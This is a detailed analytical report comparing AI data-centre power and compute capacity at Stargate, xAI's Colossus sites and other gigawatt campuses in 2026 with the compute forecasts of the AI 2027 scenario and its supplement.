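Installing the chips and testing the power and cooling equipment around them are likelier causes of this delay than a shortage of electricity. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that problems with such equipment took the campus offline for days at a time during its first winter. By March 2026 the gas plant looked complete, and the large substation had been nearly ready for two months. But satellite images can't rule out a shortage, because a substation can look complete before it carries any power.

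Cleanview concludes more broadly that on-site generation has proved slower than the grid. Its main comparison is with Amazon's grid-connected campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which passed 1 GW in March 2026. Abilene is a poor test of this claim because it depends on both on-site and grid power. The evidence that on-site generation costs more is stronger. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, while an empty building without on-site power typically costs $9 billion to $11 billion.

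### The cancelled expansion

OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW in March 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI decided to put the capacity elsewhere and that Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. The expansion was probably the one OpenAI listed at 600 MW in September 2025, since 600 MW of IT power would need at least 840 MW in total.

The cancellation removed 0.9 GW from OpenAI's plans but did not reduce the total planned for the country. OpenAI may still use some of that capacity, because Microsoft also rents computing to it. A total of announced capacity should count this site once, under Microsoft.

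### The other sites

None of the six other campuses from 2025 had confirmed working capacity by the end of 2026, and most of their capacity will come after the period AI 2027 covers.

Shackelford County, the second Texas site, has the most detailed schedule. Workers began clearing land in August 2025, and by April 2026 the steel frames of three of its ten buildings were going up. Vantage had promised to hand over the first building in late 2026, but a filing with the Texas licensing authority lists its completion date as 15 February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months to install and test equipment, and so estimates that the building will begin operating in August 2027. It projects that two more will follow by November, bringing the site to 420 MW of IT power at the end of 2027, and that all ten will be running by November 2028.

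Unlike Abilene, Shackelford is meant to run on its own gas supply. Vantage ordered more than 670 piston engines, which can generate 2.58 GW in total. The site is a more direct test of whether on-site power is faster, but there will be no result before 2027.

Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus, has had trouble securing its gas supply. It is the largest of the seven earlier sites, with about 2.2 GW of facility power, and its developers plan to power it with 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it. In March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied the gas. Environmental groups have also asked federal regulators for more time for public comment, which Cleanview warns could delay the project by years.

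In July, ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), an article in the Russian trade press, relayed a SemiAnalysis estimate that the gas problem could delay the campus by a year or two. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, still projected completion in the last quarter of 2028. That date now looks optimistic, since the finished buildings can't operate without fuel.

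SoftBank's two sites are also behind the September 2025 schedule, under which they would reach up to 1.5 GW by about March 2027. Lordstown is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment, and Epoch AI doubts that its data centre will exceed 0.3 GW. OpenAI expected the site to be operational in 2026, but Epoch AI projects 214 MW of IT power in March 2027.

The rest of the 1.5 GW would have to come from Milam County, where Epoch AI does not expect the full 1.2 GW until late 2028. Regulatory filings gave October 2026 as the delivery date for the first building there, but delivery means only that the tenant can move in. With the same six-month allowance as at Shackelford, the building would start operating in about April 2027.

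The two Midwestern campuses were at the foundation stage in early 2026, and Epoch AI expects both to finish in late 2028. Port Washington, also a Vantage project, would draw 70% of its power from solar, wind and batteries. DTE Energy, the local utility, would supply all the electricity for the Saline Township campus, and the project would pay for a battery system.

Local opposition has so far affected future projects more than these. Lordstown banned further data centres, but Epoch AI still listed the Stargate site there in September. Residents of Saline Township have campaigned against the Michigan campus but have not stopped construction. The dispute over the New Mexico pipeline is more serious because it affects the fuel supply for a site already under construction.

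Meanwhile, OpenAI has looked for capacity it can use sooner. In *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, Uko (2026) reported in September that both companies were seeking sites of 20 to 30 MW while their gigawatt projects lagged. A 30 MW site would have less than a third of the IT power of one Abilene building.

### The position at the end of 2026

The table gives facility power for the eight American campuses. "Under construction" includes all remaining planned capacity at a site where work has begun, including buildings not yet started. The figures for Milam County, Port Washington and Saline Township date from April 2026.

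| Site | Announced | Under construction | Delivered | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0–0.3 GW | 0.9–1.2 GW | late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | 2.0 GW | 0 | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | 2.2 GW | 0 | late 2028, possibly 2029–30 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | 1.2 GW | none confirmed | late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 1.3 GW | 0 | late 2028 |
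| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | 1.4 GW | 0 | late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | up to 0.3 GW | up to 0.3 GW | 0 | March 2027 |
| Pike County, Ohio | about 10 GW | none reported | 0 | 2032 |
| **Total** | **about 19.6 GW** | **8.4–8.7 GW** | **0.9–1.2 GW** | |

Excluding Pike County, the announced total is 9.6 GW, of which 9% to 12% was working. Including it lowers the share to about 5%, but this is a poor measure of the programme's progress because nobody planned for Pike County to deliver any capacity before 2028.

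A broader definition of Stargate would raise the delivered total. OpenAI counts its projects with CoreWeave as part of Stargate, and in Epoch AI's September series six American CoreWeave sites were already operating, with OpenAI as the user. Together they had 637 MW of IT power, more than Abilene's confirmed capacity at the time of Oracle's call. At a PUE of 1.4 they would add 0.9 GW, for a total of 1.8 to 2.0 GW. It is unclear whether OpenAI counts all six sites. Epoch AI also expected the first 200 MW of a Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates in December 2026, but that campus is outside the American programme.

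### Comparison with OpenBrain

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has 2 GW across its campuses in late 2025 and is building enough to double that through 2026. The scenario's chart shows a higher figure for 2026, 6 GW.

At the end of 2025, Stargate's Abilene site had 0.29 GW of facility power, about a seventh of the 2 GW in OpenBrain's network. A year later it had 0.9 to 1.2 GW, while OpenBrain would have 4 GW even if its power only doubled. The scenario therefore looks far too optimistic if OpenBrain is compared with Stargate, but about right if it is compared with OpenAI as a whole, which reported 1.9 GW for 2025.

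At the end of 2025, Abilene's 206 MW of IT power made up only 11% of OpenAI's 1.9 GW, which is probably also IT power. OpenAI rents the rest elsewhere. Epoch AI's series attributes about 400 MW more to OpenAI at a Microsoft site and four CoreWeave sites. Two other Microsoft sites, which OpenAI and Microsoft share, had another 520 MW. Even if OpenAI used all of that, these sites and Abilene together had only about 1.1 GW of IT power, which leaves roughly 0.8 GW at sites that the series does not link to OpenAI. OpenAI's network is thus more scattered than a list of Stargate campuses suggests, and AI 2027 was right to describe OpenBrain's power as a network rather than one giant site.

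Stargate is a better test of how fast a company can add dedicated campuses. OpenBrain needs to add 2 GW during 2026 to double its power. Abilene added 0.6 to 0.9 GW that year, or 29% to 43% of the requirement, and no other Stargate campus is known to have added capacity. To match OpenBrain, a company would have needed two to four projects like Abilene at the same stage of construction.

The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation, and Epoch AI expects the first one at Shackelford to take two years. A campus that broke ground in late 2025 could therefore add little or nothing to the 2026 total. Most of the capacity added in 2026 was at sites where work had begun by early 2025, before AI 2027 came out.

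The same lead times limit what Stargate can add by December 2027, when OpenBrain has 10 GW in the forecast. On current schedules, Abilene, Lordstown and the first three Shackelford buildings would have about 2 GW of facility power. If the whole Milam County campus also opened a year early, the total would be a little over 3 GW. To reach 10 GW, OpenAI would need about 7 GW from outside the Stargate campuses.

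## Colossus: announced and delivered capacity

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its two data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, much faster than OpenAI's partners built Abilene. It reused existing buildings and generated much of the electricity itself. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and goes by the name SpaceXAI.

The table combines the dated estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and *Colossus 2* with the figures Epoch AI gave for the second site at the end of November 2026. The facility power figures assume a peak PUE of 1.4.

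| Date | Colossus 1, IT power | Colossus 2, IT power | Both, facility power | Both, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2024 | 139 MW | 0 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | 278 MW | 0 | 0.4 GW | 200,000 |
| 22 July 2025 | 340 MW | 0 | 0.5 GW | 276,000 |
| 19 October 2025 | 268 MW | 239 MW | 0.7 GW | 487,000 |
| 13 January 2026 | 340 MW | 239 MW | 0.8 GW | 554,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 340 MW | 490 MW | 1.2 GW | 832,000 |
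| 15 June 2026 | 340 MW | 946 MW | 1.8 GW | 1.39 million |
| 30 November 2026 | 340 MW | 1,246 MW | 2.2 GW | 1.75 million |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | 340 MW | 1,531 MW | 2.6 GW | 2.10 million |

Work on Colossus 1 began on 24 April 2024 in a former Electrolux building. A little over four months later it had 100,000 H100s running on 139 MW. The first building at Abilene took 16 months and had only 103 MW.

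Epoch AI cut its estimate for autumn 2025 to 268 MW because satellite images showed that xAI had removed some of its chillers while it was still building the cooling towers that would replace them. It restored the full 340 MW from 7 November because a third substation was due that autumn. Images from February 2026 show the substation connected, but the exact date is a guess. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent the whole site, giving figures of more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips, which supports the total.

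xAI started Colossus 2 in early March 2025 by buying a million-square-foot warehouse. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* reports that 119 chillers were there by 22 August, enough to cool about 200 MW. The first cluster was running by 19 October, less than eight months after the purchase.

### The gigawatt claims

On 17 January 2026, Musk said that Colossus 2 was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would grow to 1.5 GW in April. Epoch AI replied with a satellite image. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, the site had enough cooling for about 350 MW, and Epoch AI thought it would probably reach 1 GW in May.

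Epoch AI's timeline lists 239 MW of IT power at the site that week. The 350 MW figure is higher, probably because xAI had installed cooling equipment for chips that were not yet running. Even with Colossus 1 and cooling included, the total was about 0.8 GW, still less than claimed.

Musk may have been describing the finished site. xAI advertised it as having 550,000 Blackwell chips, which would need about 1.15 GW of IT power at the 2,090 W per chip calculated earlier for a GB200 system. In January the site had about 110,000 of these chips.

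SpaceX later gave much smaller numbers in its S-1, the prospectus American companies file before selling shares to the public. It described a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of 110,000 GB300 chips with 220 MW, and a further phase of at least 220,000 chips with over 400 MW. A company can face lawsuits over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures are more trustworthy than a post on social media.

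How late the gigawatt arrived depends on whether it includes cooling.

| Musk's claim | Date claimed | When facility power reached it | When IT power reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | January 2026 | between April and June 2026 | November 2026 |
| 1.5 GW | April 2026 | between June and November 2026 | February 2027 (projected) |

The first gigawatt was three to five months late on the more generous measure, and both steps are about ten months behind on IT power. That is still very fast construction, but listing the site at 1 GW of delivered capacity in January would have overstated its IT power fourfold.

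Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world* credited Epoch AI with finding that xAI had passed 1 GW, although Epoch AI had disputed this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used Colossus as a case study and found that company announcements did not match the activity visible in satellite images.

Epoch AI's forecasts held up better. In November 2025 it expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100e during 2026, and its latest estimate is 1.475 million.

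### 946 or 1,246 MW

On 6 November, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus. By 30 November, its database listed the site first, at 1,246 MW.

Epoch AI has not explained the change. Its log of database revisions, *AI data centers updates*, lists none for Colossus 2 between 19 October and 6 November, so the increase came after 6 November. The increase is 300 MW and 363,000 H100e, each 51% of what Epoch AI had expected the third building to add by February 2027. Epoch AI most likely now thinks about half of that expansion is already running, but it could also have revised its view of the first two buildings.

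The older figure comes almost entirely from SpaceX. The three phases in the prospectus add up to 830 MW, which Epoch AI reads as the power of the servers alone. Multiplying by 1.14 for switches and other equipment gives 946 MW. If SpaceX had meant all IT power, the right figure would be 830 MW.

Epoch AI made two checks in June that did not rely on the prospectus. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, and the power supply about 900 MW. Both are a little below 946 MW, but close enough to show that the phase described in the prospectus was mostly in place.

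Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, is larger than any of these gaps. It would put a 946 MW site anywhere from 680 to 1,320 MW, a range that includes the newer figure. Claims about which campus is the world's largest are therefore weak when the leaders are a few hundred megawatts apart. The ranking also depends on the measure. Even in early November, when New Carlisle had more power, Colossus 2 had more computing capacity.

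### Turbines, batteries and substations

xAI did not wait for the grid at either site. At Colossus 1, the first mobile gas generators arrived about four months before the data centre started up in September 2024. By May 2025 the local utility was supplying 150 MW, and xAI had asked for another 150. Cleanview reports that the site's original permit covered 15 gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the peak.

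xAI removed many of the turbines once its substations were ready. Cleanview counted 12 left, which can generate about 198 MW, and 300 MW from the grid brings the total to roughly 500 MW. That fits the estimated peak need of 476 MW. The site also has 119 Megapacks, large Tesla batteries that can cover sudden jumps in demand.

Colossus 2 relies much more on gas. Its turbines are just across the state border in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly because xAI expected faster approval there. Cleanview estimates the generating capacity for the site at about 1,300 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, that would support 930 MW of IT power, almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate for June.

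The power supply Cleanview counted would not support the newer estimate of 1,246 MW of IT power. A site with that much IT power needs about 1,740 MW in total at a PUE of 1.4, and nearly 1,500 MW even at 1.2. Either xAI has added a lot of supply since Cleanview's count or the estimate is too high. More turbines seem quite possible, given how many xAI was installing in 2026.

The Memphis sites are a strong counterexample to Cleanview's conclusion that on-site power has been slower than the grid. Colossus 2 went from nothing to 946 MW of IT power in a little over 15 months, while the two Abilene buildings that started at about the same time, in March 2025, were not running until at least late May 2026. But xAI's speed may be hard to copy legally, because the company seems to have started many turbines before it had permits.

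### The pollution case

On 14 April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary. The plaintiffs allege that the companies built and ran 27 turbines at Southaven without the air permits and pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires (Jones, 2026, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*). According to the complaint, xAI installed and started the turbines between August and December 2025, when Colossus 2's first cluster came online.

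The number of turbines without permits later grew to 59, according to emails from regulators that Stanciuc (2026) reported on in July in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. Within five miles of the site, about 94% of residents on the Tennessee side are Black. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged annual emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer.

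The federal government sided with xAI. In June, the Justice Department asked to join the NAACP's air permit suit against the company and have it dismissed, arguing that the NAACP could not continue over the government's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's constitutional argument on 19 October. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

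xAI's own motion to dismiss failed too, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reported on 1 November. The court did not accept that the turbines were exempt from the Clean Air Act. It has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

The case could affect the power figures because the NAACP wants the court to stop xAI from operating the gas plant. If the NAACP wins, much of Colossus 2 could lose its electricity while the chips stay in place. In September, Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* still described dozens of temporary turbines as the expansion's power source. Abilene faces less of this risk because its gas plant has a permit and the campus relies mostly on the grid.

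### The supplement's forecast for xAI

Dean expected xAI to own 2% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2024 and 9% at the end of 2027. The supplement gives xAI's share of use in 2027 as 12%. This contradicts the 9% figure, because Dean assumed that xAI would use all of its own chips and mentioned no rented ones.

The 9% is probably the intended figure. Dean's 2027 shares for all owners total exactly 100% with xAI at 9%. The shares for users total about 105% with xAI at 12% and about 102% with xAI at 9%, and the 2-point excess is small enough to come from rounding.

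| | H100e | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's two sites, November 2026 | 1.75 million | 2.2 GW |
| xAI's two sites, planned for February 2027 | 2.1 million | 2.6 GW |
| Supplement, December 2027, at 9% | 9 million | 5.0 GW |
| Supplement, December 2027, at 12% | 12 million | 6.6 GW |

The supplement's rows use its figure for new chips, 550 W per H100e. At 620 W, the average for the whole stock, the values would be 5.6 and 7.4 GW.

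xAI's planned sites would have about half the power in the lower forecast but less than a quarter of the computing capacity, because Colossus 2 needs about 1,200 W of facility power per H100e, more than twice what Dean assumed for 2027.

Rubin chips could close part of the gap. At 340 to 400 W each, the missing 6.9 million H100e would need 2.3 to 2.8 GW, bringing xAI's total to 5 GW or slightly more. But xAI added only about 1.4 GW of facility power in the year to November 2026, so it would have to add power roughly twice as fast in 2027. Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2 ends with the third building. Komersant reported a plan for 2 GW across the whole complex, which is also far short of 5 GW.

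xAI fell behind early. Dean expected it to add 1.3 million H100e in 2025 after spending about $30 billion on servers. The two sites added around 450,000. Their combined total passed the level that Dean forecast for the end of 2025, about 1.5 million, at some point between June and November 2026.

Dean's forecast seems to be further off on the price of compute than on how much xAI would spend. Dean had xAI's total hardware spending reach around $100 billion by 2027. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, cites an expected $70 billion of capital spending across SpaceX in 2026 alone, although part of that pays for rockets and satellites. To get 9 million H100e for $100 billion, xAI would have to pay about $11,000 for each one, which is less than even Dean's average of $15,000 for 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e in June and had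 cost $35.8 billion, including the building and power equipment, or about $32,000 per H100e. At that price, $100 billion would buy 3.1 million.

xAI's share of the world total has still grown. *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, gives 20.2 million H100e worldwide at the end of March, of which xAI had 3% to 4%. Its 1.75 million in November would be 4% to 5.5% of the 32 to 41 million probably running at the end of the year.

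### Who uses the chips

The assumption that xAI would use everything it owns has proved wrong. Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* puts Anthropic's payments at $15 billion a year. Cursor, an AI coding software company that SpaceX has acquired, also uses Colossus 2.

SpaceX has not broken down Colossus 2 by customer, so any split is a guess. Robonomics' *SpaceX* uses the size of the payments to estimate that Anthropic has about 95,000 Blackwell chips there, in addition to all of Colossus 1. Google has leased another 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. If Google's chips are also Blackwells, the two companies rent about 800,000 H100e, a little under half of what SpaceXAI owns.

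That would leave SpaceXAI with around 950,000 H100e for its own models, or 2% to 3% of the world's working total. Dean put its share of use at 2% in 2024. SpaceXAI therefore owns much more AI computing than it did then, but its share of use has barely grown and is far below the 9% or 12% in the forecast.

SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1 but rents its chips to Anthropic, so a total that mixes lists of owners and users would count the site's 340 MW twice. AI 2027 measures OpenBrain by the compute it uses, so in a comparison with OpenBrain the 340 MW counts towards Anthropic.

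Renting to competitors has also changed how SpaceXAI pays for its data centres. Dean expected "decent AI revenue" and Musk's backing to fund the expansion. Gerut reports that SpaceX's AI segment took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times the second-quarter figure. Anthropic's full rate of $1.25 billion a month would account for about half of that. Anthropic's contract runs through May 2029, well past the end of Dean's forecast, though Musk has called it a short-term deal.

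## Other gigawatt campuses and what 2027 would require

In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five American campuses, including Abilene and Colossus 2, to reach 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The other three were Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, Microsoft's at Fayetteville, Georgia, and Meta's Prometheus in New Albany, Ohio. The table compares this forecast with the latest estimates and adds the dates for IT power, the measure Epoch AI now uses to rank sites.

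| Campus | Forecast date for 1 GW | IT power, November 2026 | Facility power, November 2026 | Reached 1 GW of facility power | Reached 1 GW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1,037 MW | 1.24 GW | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.74 GW | by June 2026 | November 2026 |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 636 MW | 0.76 GW | no | no |
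| Prometheus | May 2026 | 676 MW | 0.81 GW | no (projected July 2027) | no (projected July 2028) |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1.15 GW | November 2026 | no (finished size is 824 MW) |

The facility figures assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for the other two.

Three of the five campuses had reached 1 GW of facility power by the end of November, each two to four months late. Only two had reached 1 GW of IT power by then, both about nine months late. Facility power is the fair measure, and checking the forecast against a ranking by IT power would make the forecast look much worse than it was.

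Abilene is the least certain of the three successes. Without its last two buildings, whose opening date is an extrapolation, it had only 865 MW. The two failures are more certain, since both campuses would be below 1 GW even at a PUE of 1.4, with Fayetteville at 0.89 GW and Prometheus at 0.95 GW. However, the usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4, so either could be above 1 GW, and Epoch AI had described Fayetteville as a borderline case from the start. Epoch AI made both the forecast and the estimates used to grade it, so an error in its methods could affect both.

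The forecast was more accurate for the five campuses' combined power. In mid-July 2026, when all five should have passed 1 GW, they had about 4.2 GW of facility power in total. By the end of November they had 5.7 GW, because Colossus 2 had grown well past 1 GW.

### New Carlisle

Amazon owns the chips at New Carlisle, and Anthropic uses them. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) dates the first land clearing to February 2024. Seven buildings with 398 MW of IT power were operating by June 2025, and the campus grew to 626 MW in December and 910 MW in March 2026. The campus took about 25 months to go from bare land to 1 GW of facility power.

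Most of these dates are inferences. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, and allows longer if cooling or power equipment is missing. The last two buildings, which took the campus past 1 GW of IT power, still had unfinished generators and cooling in a June 2026 image, so Epoch AI added four months to its usual allowance and dated their start to October 2026. The best outside check dates from October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips were running in Indiana. That fits the seven buildings that Epoch AI counted as working.

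Amazon plans another 14 buildings at New Carlisle, which would bring the campus to 1,925 MW of IT power in March 2028. Epoch AI estimated that date from foundations visible in May 2026, adding the 22 months that earlier buildings had taken from the same stage. New Carlisle is therefore unlikely to add capacity in 2027. The new buildings would hold Amazon's next chip, Trainium 3, which uses about 960 W of IT power per H100e, or 1,150 W with cooling. That is twice what Dean assumed for new chips in 2027.

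### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta built Prometheus from ordinary data-centre buildings, rented halls and large weatherproof tents spread across a business park. According to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*, the first five buildings took two to three years each, and the tents halved the construction time. To power the tents, Meta signed a ten-year deal with the energy company Williams for two 200 MW gas plants that do not depend on the grid.

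The tents were ready before the power plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026) reports that infrared drone video from 31 August 2026 showed hot air leaving four of the six tents beside the southern plant. Turbines making up 69% of that plant's capacity (139 MW) were running, about the same share as the tents emitting hot air. At the northern site, 12 tents looked finished, but none of the turbines were running in August. All the turbines were installed by 8 September but were still idle.

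Epoch AI estimates that both plants were fully working by 30 November, raising the campus from 471 to 676 MW of IT power. The estimate relies on the plants' published schedules, so it could be too high. An earlier Epoch AI series had already overestimated Prometheus, putting the campus at 785 MW by the end of October. Three rented buildings should bring it to 868 MW in July 2027. The last six tents need a third gas plant, due in the third quarter of 2028, and would complete the campus at 1,022 MW.

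Meta's next campus, Hyperion, in rural Louisiana, is much larger. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* puts its announced size at 5 GW of IT capacity. None of it was operating as of late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects 1,117 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and 2,064 MW, or 41% of the announced size, at the end of 2029.

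Those dates also depend on the electricity supply. Three of the nine main buildings were complete by September 2026, and their cooling was almost finished. The projection for 2028 assumes that they will start up at the same time as two neighbouring gas plants, which the utility Entergy expects to have ready by the end of that year. The finished buildings could stand unused for two years, although a smaller supply from the grid might let some of them start earlier. Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase has slipped by almost a year from January 2028.

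In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to pay for seven gas plants in Louisiana, in addition to three already planned. The ten plants would have a capacity of 7.5 GW and expand the state's grid by more than 30%. A campus with 5 GW of IT power would need 6 to 7 GW in total, so the plants are about the right size for the announced campus. Most of that capacity will come too late to count towards the 2027 forecast.

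### Fairwater

The Fayetteville campus is one of two that Microsoft calls Fairwater, and OpenAI probably uses both. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) puts its IT power at 321 MW in October 2025 and 636 MW from June 2026, and projects no further growth. Two more buildings were under construction on the campus in May, but their tenant is unknown. If Microsoft takes them, the site could pass 1 GW.

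The other Fairwater campus is in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Its first building began operating in April 2026, a month later than Epoch AI had forecast. The building has a capacity of 369 MW, or about 440 MW including cooling, which is less than a third of the 1,480 MW that the regional grid operator had planned to supply to Microsoft there in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) projects 737 MW in February 2027 and 2,263 MW in May 2028, which would make the campus the largest site in the database. Nearly all the growth between those dates depends on nine buildings for which Microsoft was still levelling the ground in May 2026, and Epoch AI assumes they will take two years. In November 2025, Epoch AI had expected the whole campus to be working by September 2027. Microsoft has since changed the design, so some of the eight-month delay is due to the new plan rather than slow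 construction.

### The record for a single site

From mid-2024, the record for the largest AI data centre by IT power doubled every ten months. Epoch AI based this trend on six records, from a Google site with 237 MW in August 2024 to Colossus 2 with 946 MW in June 2026. With so few data points, the doubling time is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 8 to 13 months. Epoch AI also estimates that the record for computing capacity doubled every seven months from August 2024. It grew faster than the power record because newer chips perform more computation per watt.

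The power record has recently fallen slightly behind its trend, which gives 1,400 MW at the end of November 2026, compared with 1,246 MW for Colossus 2. The gap should widen in 2027. By the end of that year the trend reaches about 3,400 MW, while the largest site with a projected date, again Colossus 2, would have 1,531 MW. The sites due to set records in 2028 are about half the size the trend implies. Epoch AI cautions that this is weak evidence of a slowdown, since the projected dates could move either way.

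Two more sites are due to pass 1 GW of IT power in 2027. Google's Goodnight campus in Texas should have 1,006 MW in October, and a campus that the developer QTS is building in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should have 1,133 MW in November. Either would not reach 1 GW until after 2027 if it ran as late as the 2026 campuses.

### What delays a campus

Some announced capacity is never built. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to abandon or scale back 51% of the giant projects they proposed between 2021 and 2024. One reason is that developers often apply in several regions at once and build only on the best site, as Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) explains.

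In May 2026 Goldman Sachs analysts also expected about 60% of the remaining capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and 50% over two years. Historically, about 72% of American data centres scheduled to open within a year did so on time. The analysts named shortages of equipment and labour as the most common causes of delay.

Electricity supply is the best-documented constraint on the campuses described here. FutureSearch reported years-long waits for grid connections, and Goldman Sachs warns that some parts of the country may have to turn data centres away. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft had spread its Fairwater sites across several regions to get enough power. Developers who generate their own electricity need turbines, and Prometheus and Hyperion both have finished or nearly finished halls that cannot run without them. Many companies want this equipment at the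 same time. Cleanview found that the Stargate developers alone are building 6.8 GW of their own generation.

The evidence about transformers is more general. FutureSearch's long waiting times are for whole markets, and Epoch AI's timelines for these campuses do not attribute any delay to a transformer. The timelines do show that electrical work can finish late in construction. At New Carlisle in February 2026, five buildings had completed roofs but unfinished generators, and the buildings probably opened the following month.

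Chips are harder to assess because cameras outside a building can't see them. The first Fairwater building in Wisconsin looked complete in January 2026 and began operating in April. A building in Georgia had all its cooling and power equipment in place in February but probably wasn't running until June. Companies install and test the chips during those months. A late delivery and slow testing would look the same from above, so neither case shows that chips were in short supply.

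Financing does not seem to have delayed any of the five campuses, but it could become a constraint. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, including the chips. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, expects the 14 largest publicly traded data-centre operators to invest close to $750 billion in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025. The weakest borrowers may be neoclouds, which are companies such as CoreWeave that rent out chips. Arnold notes that their contracts with large customers mostly last five years, much less than the life of the data centres they are building. If demand fell, they would still owe money on buildings without tenants.

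As with Stargate, local opposition mostly threatens sites that have not been built. Baxtel's *xAI*, a news page from a data-centre directory, reports that Memphis city councillors voted 7–5 on 6 October 2026 to postpone, for a second time, a decision on a 12-month moratorium on new data centres. A moratorium would freeze new approvals, so it would limit xAI's growth in the city more than it would reduce the capacity already working there.

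### What the forecast needs in 2027

The supplement's 60 million new H100e for 2027, at 550 W each, would need 33 GW of new data-centre power.

The chip supply looks achievable. If sales kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the 33 million H100e sold in 2026 would become about 82 million in 2027. Not all of these would be running by December. About 65 million new H100e would start running during 2027 if the delay between sale and operation were one quarter, and about 52 million if it were two. Dean's 60 million falls between those figures. Both estimates depend on sales growing at that rate for another year and on Rubin chips arriving on time and in volume.

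The chips' power needs depend on how many are Rubins. An all-Rubin supply would need 20 to 24 GW, but if Rubin and Blackwell each provided half of the new computing, the total would be about 43 GW. An average of 550 W requires Rubin to supply roughly three-quarters of the new computing, which would take a little under half of the chips because each Rubin provides so much computing. So 33 GW is a reasonable middle estimate, although Dean reached it using too high a Rubin figure and without allowing for the older chips that companies will still be buying.

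Known construction sites fall short of 33 GW. The milestones that Epoch AI's database lists for 2027, updated for Prometheus and Colossus 2, add about 6.8 GW of IT power at 29 sites. Milestones dated 1 January 2028 add another 1.3 GW. At the database's average PUE of 1.3, the 6.8 GW becomes 8.8 GW of facility power. The database covers 46% of the world's computing today. If these sites make up the same share of new capacity, the world would add about 19 GW of facility power in 2027.

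Delays could reduce this sharply because many of the sites are due late in the year. If every site opened four months late, about as late as Abilene, half of the 6.8 GW would move into 2028. The world total would then be about 10 GW, or 13 GW if the sites due in December 2026 also slipped into 2027. Goldman Sachs's 50% to 60% discount doesn't fit here because it applies to developers' own schedules, while Epoch AI bases most of its dates on visible progress.

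However, the list for 2027 is almost certainly incomplete. The same series has 9.7 GW of IT power opening in 2026, and construction is unlikely to slow by 30% while chip sales more than double. Epoch AI adds a site only after work has begun, and xAI needed less than eight months to turn a warehouse into the first part of Colossus 2. Some of the capacity that opens in late 2027 may therefore be at sites where work has not yet started.

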